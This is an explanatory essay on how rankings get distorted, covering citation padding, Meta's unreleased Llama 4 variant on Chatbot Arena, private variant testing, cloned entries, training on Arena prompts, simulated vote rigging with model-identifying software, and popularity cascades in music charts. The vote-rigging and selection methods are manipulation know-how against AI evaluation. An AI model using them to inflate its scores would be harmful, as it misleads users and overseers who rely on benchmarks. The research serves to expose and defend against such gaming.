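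A paper's byline may also be false. The ResearchGate accounts used invented names, so the reference lists show who gained citations but not who paid for them. Sellers may also cite unrelated authors to make a list look natural. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes another network, in which the researchers who gained the most citations denied any involvement and said they had reported the papers to publishers themselves.

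### Why thresholds catch honest authors

A maximum rate of self-citation would be a poor test for cheating, because honest rates vary widely. In the Italian data, professors at the 75th percentile for number of past papers cited themselves about 2.6 times as often per new paper as those at the 25th, other things being equal. Specialists also cited themselves more than people who worked across many subjects, and a prolific scientist in a tiny specialty may have written half of the relevant literature.

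The counting method can make honest researchers look even worse. Many studies count a citation as a self-citation if the citing and cited papers share any author. Abramo and colleagues found an Italian researcher whose self-citation rate was 92% by this definition, among the highest of 100,000 leading scientists. She had written nearly all her papers with a colleague who cited himself heavily, and this method counted his self-citations as hers. When Abramo and colleagues counted only her own citations to her own work, her rate was below 25%.

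Even an accurate threshold can flag mostly honest people if gaming is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 authors are gaming their citations, and a threshold catches 80 of them but also 2% of the other 9,900. It would flag 278 people, 198 of them innocent. A higher threshold would spare more innocent authors but miss more cheats, who could also learn to stay just below it.

Ignoring all self-citations would avoid accusing anyone, but Abramo and colleagues object that it would remove about ten apparently legitimate citations for every extra self-citation that followed the reform. They would rather have editors and reviewers look for irrelevant references before publication. Software can at least flag papers for them to check first. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 50 papers that cited suspicious authors unusually often. In 18 of them, the suspicious author's work was listed in the bibliography but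 never cited in the text.

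## Llama 4 and the dispute over private testing

Chatbot developers can inflate their scores by showing voters several versions of a model and publishing the score of whichever does best, much as padded reference lists inflate citation counts. This practice became controversial in April 2025, after Meta advertised a high Arena score for a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick that the public could not download.

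### Meta's chat-tuned entry

Meta released two models on April 5, Maverick and the smaller Scout, both free to download. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The score ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

People soon noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with the standing instructions Meta recommended. The Arena version turned out to be a different model. Meta had mentioned that it was experimental, but readers could easily take that to mean an early release of the same model. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter article about the launch, called this "sneaky" and criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result.

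In an April 8 response quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered a "customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to change its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The model's answers in those battles were long and heavily formatted, with a lot of emoticons.

Arena also added the downloadable version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd on April 12. The Decoder warns against reading too much into exact ranks, because many models had nearly equal scores and an older Qwen model was ahead of two widely used Claude models. Still, the version Meta advertised had ranked second, far above the one people got.

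Length and formatting don't seem to explain most of the experimental version's high rank, since it fell only from second to fifth with style control. We can't tell from the ranks alone whether voters liked its tone or emoticons, which style control doesn't adjust for, or whether the extra tuning made its answers more useful in conversation.

Some critics also accused Meta of training its models on the questions in standard tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the company's head of generative AI, denied this and blamed the uneven quality on hosting services that were still setting the models up. Setup problems could explain why Maverick did worse on some sites than on others, but not the Arena result, because Arena had tested a separate model.

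When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company, he told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts. Fortune (2026) also reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

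### Counting the private variants

The Maverick entry was public, though its nature was unclear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also been testing many other models on Arena under anonymous labels. Eight of the paper's thirteen researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, so they had a stake in the matter and inside experience of it.

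LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the site's rules, describes how private testing worked. LMArena added the unreleased model to ordinary battles under an anonymous label and collected votes until the score settled or the developer withdrew the model. It then gave the developer the score and up to 20% of the votes. The public leaderboard listed only released models, so if a developer tested ten variants and released one, the other nine scores would stay private.

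Singh and colleagues looked for these variants with a script that entered about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. The script then voted for a tie, and Arena's filter should have discarded those battles anyway. In 5,864 battles, it found 64 private models whose answers named their makers. Meta had 27, Google 10 and Amazon 7. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43. None of the private models came from a university.

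Asking a model who made it is not very reliable. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass questions on to other companies' models, replied that they were ChatGPT. The researchers recognised those from their labels but may have misattributed others. The period also ended just before the Llama 4 launch, when Meta would have had unusually many candidates to test. The researchers could use the script to count the variants but not to find their scores, so the results don't show how much Meta gained from having so many.

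Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena rejects this, saying that it published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could have models tested under them if there was room. It also says that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

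Both sides are partly right. The policy for testing unreleased models was public, but in the same reply Arena promised that a future version would say explicitly that every developer could test several variants. Until then, a small laboratory could have read the policy without realising that a competitor was testing dozens.

### The best of several noisy scores

A company that tests many variants can gain points even if they are all equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this in March 2025 by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

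Arena replied, correctly, that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, and with margins that wide, two identical models will differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the criticism that a company testing privately can choose which score to publish, and will choose the higher one, 1,069, even if it was higher only by luck.

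If the company had entered only one copy, it would have been equally likely to get either score, for an average of 1,060.5. Choosing the better copy gained it 8.5 points over that average, half the 17-point gap between the two.

The same calculation works for any number of variants. When a model meets opponents of similar strength, its score after n votes has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of several equally good variants will then, on average, score too high by

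gain from luck = c × 347/√n

where c depends on the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The gain rises slowly because each new variant has to beat the luckiest of all the earlier ones. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 13 points too high, and the best of 50 about 14.

The two sides give quite similar estimates of how much private testing can raise a score. Singh and colleagues estimate 18 points for 50 identical variants, using an approximation that runs too high unless the number of variants is very large. Arena's simulation, based on its own data, gave about 11. Even 11 points can matter at the top of the leaderboard, where 14 points separated fifth place from fifteenth in November 2026.

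They disagree much more about variants that aren't identical. The revised version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives two figures for the same simulation. A summary puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix put it at about 50 points for 20. The researchers probably stand by the second figure, since the appendix explains it in detail. The two figures also imply very different spreads in the variants' scores, with a standard deviation of about 27 points for a 50-point gain from 20 variants and about 65 for a 100-point gain from 10.

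Arena replied in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objecting that the size of this gain depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose, and that the original simulation drew scores at random instead of simulating votes. The revised paper describes simulating battles and calculating scores from them, which answers the second objection but not the first. Nobody outside the companies knows how much their private variants differ.

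In a second live test, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had looked like good candidates for release in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The intervals overlap slightly here too, but if the versions were equally good, a gap of 38 points or more would turn up only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one to the other. But this is a single pair from one company, and we can't infer from it how much Meta's 27 variants differed.

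### Luck and real preference

When variants differ, the winner is usually ahead for two reasons. Voters like it more than the others, and it was also somewhat lucky. The calculation can separate these if we assume a spread. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, luck adds a standard deviation of 6.3, and the share of the winner's lead that reflects real preference is, on average,

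20² / (20² + 6.3²) = 0.91

| Variants tested | Gain if they are identical (all luck) | Gain if they differ | Part from real preference | Part from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

Luck matters less when the variants differ more, because the best variant can then win without it.

New votes remove the part of a variant's score that comes from luck. Suppose a variant whose true score is 1,400 gets 1,413 in private testing. The next few thousand votes don't depend on that result, so on those votes alone it should score about 1,400. But if voters really prefer one variant to the others, new voters will too, and it will keep that lead however many of them vote.

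Singh and colleagues call the whole gain from choosing among variants selection bias, and point out that it never disappears if the variants differ. But after unlimited votes, the remaining gain reflects how much voters prefer the chosen variant to the company's average one, not an error in the score. *Feedback on Figure 7* correctly makes this distinction, and Hays and colleagues agree that developers can't benefit from luck in private testing if only new votes count after release.

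However, Arena's previous practice was to list a model once it had 2,000 votes "since the beginning of testing", which apparently included the private votes. The best of 27 identical variants with 2,000 votes each would start about 16 points too high. After another 2,000 votes, the error in the combined score would be down to about 8 points, and it would take 18,000 new votes to reduce it to 1.6. So the luck does fade, but it is greatest on launch day, when companies advertise their scores and journalists write about them. (In its reply, Arena promised to label some of these early scores "provisional".)

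Unpublished results cause a similar problem in science. If 20 teams test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of finding an effect by accident, the chance that at least one team finds an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If journals publish only the successes, readers won't know about the failures. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979 because the unpublished studies stay in researchers' file drawers. Repeating a successful trial with new patients, like collecting new votes on a chatbot, helps show whether the first result was luck, because a real effect should appear again and an accidental one probably won't.

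### Choosing what voters prefer

Arena argues that any large gain from private testing must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The first claim is true by definition if "better" means that voters like the model more. As for the second, a company choosing among several candidates can sensibly consider the opinions of thousands of people.

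Private testing gives an advantage to companies that test more models. Singh and colleagues simulated two companies and found that the one with weaker models on average could overtake the other by testing several and picking the best. For example, suppose one company's variants average 1,400 points with a spread of 20, and its competitor's average 1,420. If the first company tests ten variants and the second enters one at random, the first will usually release a model worth about 1,429. The leaderboard would correctly show that voters prefer this model to the competitor's, but it would be misleading about which company builds better models, because the second company might have had a variant worth 1,449 that it never tested.

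Singh and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection was already common in 2024. A Google model took first place on November 14, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead a day later. A company can't develop a new model in a week, so Google probably had several versions ready. But the dates don't show that it picked the winner by private testing, because it may have already planned two releases.

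A more serious problem is that voters may prefer a variant for reasons unrelated to correctness. According to Singh and colleagues, developers often finish with several candidates that are about equally good overall but do well on different tests, and a clear lead on Arena can decide which one they release. Suppose a company has ten candidates that make equally many factual errors but differ in how friendly they sound. If voters like friendliness, the company will release the friendliest one, even if nobody there meant to flatter users. Collecting more votes won't fix this, because it will only make the friendliest variant easier to identify.

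The evidence on length and references suggests that votes partly reward attention capture. If they do, private testing gives developers an efficient way to select for it, which weakens Arena's defence.

None of this excuses the Maverick entry. Even if voters had excellent reasons to prefer the experimental version, people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

### Training on Arena's questions

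Private testing also gives developers data. A company that runs its own model can keep every prompt the model receives in battles. A developer whose model runs on someone else's computers had to use public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample. More variants bring in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, partly because Arena showed some companies' models more often. Closed models received 61.4% in total, leaving 38.6% for models with downloadable files, close to the 40.9% that Arena gives for open models in its reply. Arena was objecting to a much lower figure, 8.8%, which left out open models with more restrictive licences, such as Llama.

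Because people repeat questions, a developer with last month's questions can prepare for some of next month's, though most will be new. Cohere's records from November 2024 to April 2025 contained 197,217 single-question conversations. In an average month, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much this might help, Singh and colleagues trained a small Cohere model three times for the same number of steps, using 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each version answered the 500 questions of Arena-Hard, a test made from difficult Arena prompts, and an AI judge based on GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

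| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports a 112% relative increase in the win rate. If Arena's voters had reacted as the judge did, the improvement would be worth about 204 points on Arena's scale, far more than any of the estimates for private testing.

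Arena is right that the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on the leaderboard. Arena-Hard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, and no person voted on any of these answers. Singh and colleagues defend the test because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings. But this correlation comes from models that weren't specially trained for the comparison. A model can learn to do well with the AI judge in ways that don't work on people, as Dubois and colleagues feared with AlpacaEval, and then the correlation no longer holds for that model.

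Still, the data probably has some value. The questions come from Arena's users, and the AI judge would have to be very different from human voters for a gain this large to disappear completely. It is less clear how much Arena data would help a leading company. Singh and colleagues believe their estimate is conservative, because they barely tuned the training and big companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data. But those companies also have conversations from their own chatbots, and the Cohere model started from a low level and only drew even with Llama. If a model has already learned from millions of real conversations, a few hundred thousand more from Arena might not change it much.

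The flat MMLU scores don't settle whether the model improved. Singh and colleagues take them as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena, but a chatbot could get much better at answering everyday questions without knowing more facts for a multiple-choice exam. A fairer test would use conversations from a different site and have people judge the answers. If the model improved there as well, Arena data would be good training material. If it improved only on Arena's questions, the developer would have raised its score without making the chatbot more useful to anyone else.

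### Public copies and honest voters

A company can benefit from luck without secrecy by entering clones, identical or nearly identical copies of one model, and leaving them all on the public leaderboard. Hays and colleagues studied this case under assumptions as favourable to Arena as they could make them. They found that clones still help the company when simulated voters are honest, have no bias towards long answers and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

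The reason is what they call the "lottery ticket" effect. Each clone gets its own battles and so its own share of good or bad luck, and the company benefits from whichever clone ranks highest. Imagine ten companies with one equally good model each. Each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, there are fourteen models, and its chance of having the winner is 5/14, or 36%. With k copies and n companies, the chance is

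k / (k + n − 1)

A clone also becomes a new opponent for every other model, including the original. This changes every model's score a little and can help or hurt the clone's maker. Hays and colleagues prove that the effect on any one model is small when there are enough votes. With enough models and votes, an extra copy therefore helps the maker on average, as long as the model has a reasonable chance of coming first on a leaderboard the maker cares about and the maker isn't already certain to win there.

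To estimate the gain, they treated the scores Arena published on January 1, 2026, as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. They then added one to five clones of each model in turn and recorded the best rank any copy reached. Some models rose seven places or more with a single clone. Each additional clone helped slightly less than the one before.

Those are the larger gains. The models that benefited most were in crowded parts of the ranking, where many scores are nearly equal and a few points can move a model several places. If two identical copies of a model each received 10,000 votes, the higher-scoring copy would score only about 2 points too high on average. Between fifth and fifteenth place in November 2026, that would raise a model one or two places.

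The gains were also larger in categories with fewer votes, such as coding and expert prompts, where a typical pair of models had 30 votes or fewer. A company may care more about having the best coding model or the best open model than about ranking first overall.

When a company picks one private variant and discards the rest, new votes correct that variant's score, because the luck that got it picked doesn't affect them. Public clones differ because they all keep collecting votes. If the leading clone's score falls, another may overtake it, and the company can point to that one instead. The advantage shrinks only as every clone's score becomes more precise.

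Arena would have trouble recognising clones if it tried to ban them, because it can't inspect the files of a closed model, and Hays and colleagues note that a developer could change a copy slightly to avoid detection. Companies also have ordinary reasons to release several similar models, such as offering a cheaper version or a small update, and each release gives them another chance at a high score by luck, even if they didn't intend it.

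## Changing a ranking with planted votes, chosen prompts and added models

Clones can help a company even when every voter is honest, but dishonest voters can change a ranking more directly, and they don't have to work for the company that benefits. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used old Arena data to test the effects of planting votes that didn't reflect anyone's real preference, choosing prompts that suited one model, and adding other models to the leaderboard. They expected these methods to work because Arena's scoring resembles a voting rule with well-known weaknesses.

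### A vote between two rivals can help a third

That rule is the Borda count. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival placed below it. The candidate with the most points also has the highest average chance of being preferred to a rival.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry scores produce the same order as this average if there are enough votes and every pair meets equally often. Maximum likelihood chooses the strengths so that each model's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A stronger model has a higher predicted chance of beating every opponent, so it must also have more actual wins. Arena's reweighting corrects for showing some pairs more often than others, so its ranking should behave in much the same way.

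Suppose three invented models, Aspen, Birch and Cedar, have fought 100 battles in each pairing. Aspen and Birch each won 50 of their battles against each other. Birch beat Cedar 70 times, and Aspen beat Cedar 68 times. Birch is first, about 5 points ahead of Aspen on Arena's scale. Someone who wants Aspen to be first then plants five votes for Cedar in battles against Birch.

| Model | Average win rate before | Average win rate after |
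|---|---|---|
| Birch | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Aspen | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Cedar | 31.0% | 32.7% |

Aspen is now about 3 points ahead, although none of the new votes involved it. If the five votes had been honest, this would make sense, because losing to a weak model is evidence that Birch is weaker than it seemed.

Adding a model can have the same effect without any false votes. Suppose someone enters a fourth model, Dogwood, which loses to Aspen 75% of the time and to Birch 65%. Aspen's average win rate rises to 64.3% and Birch's to only 61.7%, so Aspen takes first place.

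This couldn't happen if one number per model were enough, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The stronger of Aspen and Birch would then do better against every newcomer. Choosing prompts exploits the same false assumption. A model that is unusually good at Hungarian gains when people ask more questions in Hungarian, even if they all vote honestly.

People have used such tactics in real elections. Kiribati, a Pacific island country, uses the Borda count for some of its elections, and Fleisig and colleagues cite research finding that insincere voting and the nomination of extra candidates both worked there.

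### Gains on 100,000 old votes

Fleisig and colleagues used a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, including Llama 3.1 and early versions of GPT-4o. They tried to raise each model's rank in turn with up to 10,000 planted votes, 10,000 battles on chosen prompts, or ten added copies of another model.

| Method | Largest gain for any model |
|---|---|
| Planted votes, checking the effect of each vote | 20 places |
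| Planted votes, using a simple rule | 15 places |
| Chosen prompts | 15 places |
| Added models | 15 places |
| Added models and chosen prompts together | 45 places |

Most models gained much less than these maximums. Adding copies of another model raised the typical model by about three places, though it raised one from 19th to fourth. Combining added models with chosen prompts raised only nine models more than ten places, so the 45-place jump is an extreme case.

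Planted votes had a more consistent effect. When the researchers checked the effect of each vote, 23 models rose more than ten places, and every model below second place could rise at least one place. The simple rule's largest gains were smaller, but it worked better near the top, bringing 15 models into the top five. Rising two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 planted votes, or 2% of the total.

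Models just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to move up, because a few extra points took them past several others. Scores at the top of Arena's text leaderboard were similarly close in November 2026.

The results for added models and chosen prompts are probably too high, because the researchers copied old battles instead of collecting new ones. The average pair of models had only about 67 votes, and with so few, two equally good models will split the votes 60–40 or wider about one time in ten. If the researchers looked for the model whose presence would help most, they would tend to find one with such lucky results, and each copy repeated that luck. A real copy would get new votes, and much of the advantage might disappear.

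Luck may matter even more for prompts in rare languages. One model rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and another from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones, but the researchers included languages with as few as 20 recorded battles. They then repeated battles from the chosen language up to 10,000 times. Models gained more when their best language had fewer battles, as we would expect if luck had exaggerated the gains. However, some models still rose by up to 14 places when the researchers grouped prompts by whether they involved things like mathematics or creativity, and these groups are probably much larger than the rare languages.

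Ordinary releases and retirements can also reorder other models without any attempt at manipulation. For 38% of the models that Fleisig and colleagues examined, including or removing one other model gave a larger boost than removing the same number of random battles could. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used a different set of 57,477 Arena votes and removed the most influential model and the 6.2% of votes that involved it. This changed the positions of 28 other models, one of them by ten places.

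### The cost on a larger leaderboard

Two groups had already studied planted votes in January 2025, using about 1.7 million past Arena votes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated someone who votes only when the model they want to move appears (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025). Although the models were labelled anonymously, software could recognise most of them from their writing with more than 95% accuracy. Moving a top-five model up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes.

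To cast those votes, the person would have to go through many more battles, between 10,000 and 196,000, because any one model appears in only a small share of them. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this would cost only about $440, mostly for building the recognition software, if the site had no defences. Arena already had some, including bot detection, and the researchers worked with it to add more.

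Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced the waste by also voting in battles between other models. In one test, the promoted model rose five or six places without appearing in a battle, as in the Aspen example. They found that hundreds of planted votes could be enough to raise a model's rank. With 20,000, the models they tested rose about ten places on average, compared with about four when they voted only in battles that included the promoted model. One model rose 15 places with about 27,000 new votes. Filtering out unlikely votes reduced these gains but didn't eliminate them.

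These were mostly older, lower-ranked models, and some of the tests assumed that the voter always knew which models had written the answers. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, software had to identify the models, and the average gain was three to five places.

A simple calculation shows why the cost rises with the number of honest votes. Suppose a model has n honest votes against equally strong opponents whose scores are fixed. If someone plants k wins for it, its odds of winning rise from even to 1 + 2k/n, so it gains

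400 × log₁₀(1 + 2k/n) points

The gain in a model's score depends only on the ratio of planted votes to honest ones. Planted wins equal to 2% of a model's honest votes add about 7 points, the gap between first and second place on the November text leaderboard. This would take 200 planted wins for a model with 10,000 honest votes and 2,000 for one with 100,000. New models have fewer honest votes than old ones, so their scores are easier to change at the time they attract the most attention.

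Fleisig and colleagues found the same roughly proportional relationship when they changed the size of their dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes by November 22. If rising two or three places there still takes up to 2% of the total, it could require as many as 185,000 planted votes. This is a rough guess, because they tested datasets only up to twice the original size, and a new model has far fewer votes than the whole leaderboard. The results apply more directly to Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, which have about as many votes as the original dataset.

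These researchers simulated planted votes instead of casting them on the live site, for good ethical reasons. The simulations show that the scoring method is vulnerable to planted votes that are counted, but not how many would get past Arena's current defences.

### How few votes can decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a ranking depends on a few votes, whether or not anyone is cheating. The method searches for the votes that most affect the order of two models, removes them and recalculates the scores. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another.

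In both cases, the version originally in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. An unexpected loss lowers a model's score more than an expected one, and the two versions were already so close that these losses decided their order.

| Data | Who or what decided the winners | Results removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
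| NBA basketball | Games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, questions about images | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions, produced a much sturdier ranking than Arena. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is probably because of its questions and its expert judges. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since the ranking was also fairly sturdy with an AI judge. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gap between first and second may have been larger. A ranking can be fragile because the leaders are close, even when every result is correct. In the basketball data, nobody had to judge which team won, but 17 games out of nearly 110,000 could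 still change first place.

The two-vote result is also a worst case. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and a dishonest voter can't delete other people's votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore also considered adding and reversing votes. In essentially the same data, their method needed five removals, three reversals or nine additions to change the leader.

They also asked how many changes it would take to put one model far enough ahead of another that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, but the figure is rough because the researchers used a quick approximation for the intervals. Someone who only wants to advertise first place doesn't need such a clear lead.

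### Has anyone rigged the votes?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of planted votes changing a model's rank on Arena. In a note in the January 2025 paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena said it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard until then. This is weak reassurance, because planted votes can look like ordinary ones, so Arena might have missed a careful attempt.

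Someone has since claimed publicly to have voted with a script and made thousands of dollars by betting on Arena's rankings. Arena's team replied that it had defences against scripted voting, and that people may not notice when it discards their votes. It isn't clear whether any of the votes counted, so the claim is evidence of a motive and perhaps an attempt, but not of a changed ranking.

Such bets still exist. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes one on the betting site Polymarket about which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The winner will be the company at the top of Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on December 31. Castle sells bot detection, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the danger, but a gambler could indeed profit from planted votes without any connection to the company those votes helped.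 The votes would have to go unnoticed only until noon that day.

A case from music shows how fake activity can decide a bet before the company running a chart corrects it. In June 2026, a song by Malcolm Todd briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but the betting site Kalshi had already settled a bet using the original chart. There is no evidence that Todd or his team were involved, and nobody has proved that a gambler paid for the streams.

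### Planted votes and padded reference lists

Researchers who look for suspicious citations can start with the person who benefits. A padded reference list includes the name of the scientist whose citation count it raises, even if that scientist didn't ask for the citations. But a long series of planted votes for Cedar over Birch can help Aspen, even though Aspen appears in none of them. An investigator would have to work out that Aspen benefited, and even then the person who planted the votes might be a gambler with no connection to Aspen's developer.

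Arena can look for patterns in accounts, network addresses and voting times, but outsiders generally can't, so they have to rely on Arena to find and report planted votes.

Cheats can also vote against a rival model, which lowers its score directly and may be enough to move another model past it. Scientists who game citations don't have this option, because they can add citations to their own papers but can't subtract any from a competitor's.

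Choosing prompts is the method most like self-citation. A scientist may have a good reason to cite their own earlier paper, and a person may ask Arena fifty questions in Croatian because they speak Croatian. Each citation can be relevant and each vote honest, so checking them one at a time won't reveal whether someone is trying to raise a citation count or a model's score.

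## Popularity cascades in music, citations and blind votes

A ranking can also go wrong when everyone is honest, if people see what others chose before they choose. In a popularity cascade, early popularity attracts more popularity, whatever an item's quality. Arena's voters see neither the models' names nor earlier votes, so cascades should be much less of a problem there than in music charts or citation counts. Popularity can still affect a model's score in a few other ways.

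### Eight versions of the same music chart

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) came close to rerunning history to see whether a hit song would be a hit the second time. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Visitors could play a song, rate it and then download it for free.

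Salganik and colleagues showed a fifth of visitors only the names of bands and songs. They divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", in which people also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so any difference in a song's success between worlds had to come from chance and from listeners influencing each other.

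In the first version of the experiment, each visitor saw the songs in random order on a grid. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that people in this second version had almost a 50% chance of playing the most popular song and about a 5% chance of playing one in the middle of the list.

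Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has equally many downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them. Their measure of unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. (With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%.) Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, give these figures for the original experiment:

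| | Inequality, counts hidden | Inequality, counts visible | Unpredictability, counts hidden | Unpredictability, counts visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order on a grid | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Most popular at the top | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

Visible counts made the hits bigger and also made it harder to predict which songs would become hits.

Quality also mattered, which Salganik and colleagues measured by a song's share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Averaging each song's rank over all eight worlds removed much of the luck, as shown by a correlation of 0.93 between the averages from the two runs. Luck can't be averaged out this way for a song outside the experiment, because it has only one world.

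This measure of quality is really a measure of taste, and Salganik and Watts later called it "appeal". They repeated the second run with 2,930 people who were older and more international. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight original worlds. It came fifth and sixth in the two new worlds.

Download counts could have produced these results without changing anyone's opinion of a song. Krumme and colleagues reproduced the results quite closely in a simulation where the counts affected only which songs people tried. A song near the top gets more listeners and therefore more downloads, while a good song near the bottom goes unheard. The older group's results fit this explanation, because its members played about twice as many songs each and their two worlds differed less.

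Krumme and colleagues also conclude that the counts did not affect what people thought of a song after playing it. This conclusion is less convincing because part of their evidence comes from visitors who never saw any counts.

More listeners wouldn't have solved the problem. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation from 2,500 plays to 100,000, the differences between worlds almost vanished if the counts were hidden, but shrank by only about a third if they were visible. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 people in which the researchers inverted the popularity ranking, and most songs' actual popularity then came to match their false ranks.

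### One planted upvote

Other people's ratings can also change how someone judges a thing they can see for themselves. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, showed this on a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months they took 101,281 new comments, gave some one upvote and others one downvote, and left the rest alone.

A single planted upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote for the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average, according to MIT News. A planted downvote attracted more downvotes, but also readers who seemed to want to correct it. The review article *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the net effect of a downvote as slightly positive and small enough to be due to chance.

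At least part of the effect of a planted vote was a change of opinion. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could follow the same users over time and found little sign that planted votes worked just by drawing in different voters. More people voted on the altered comments, but the share of upvotes also changed within the same groups of users.

The upvote's effect appeared for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT or general news. Nobody knows why, so it is hard to guess how much a visible vote count would sway people judging a chatbot's answers.

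### Citations that attract citations

In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton (1968) used interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. A chemistry laureate said that people who saw the laureate's name on a paper tended to remember that name and forget the others. Merton called this pattern the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much are given more.

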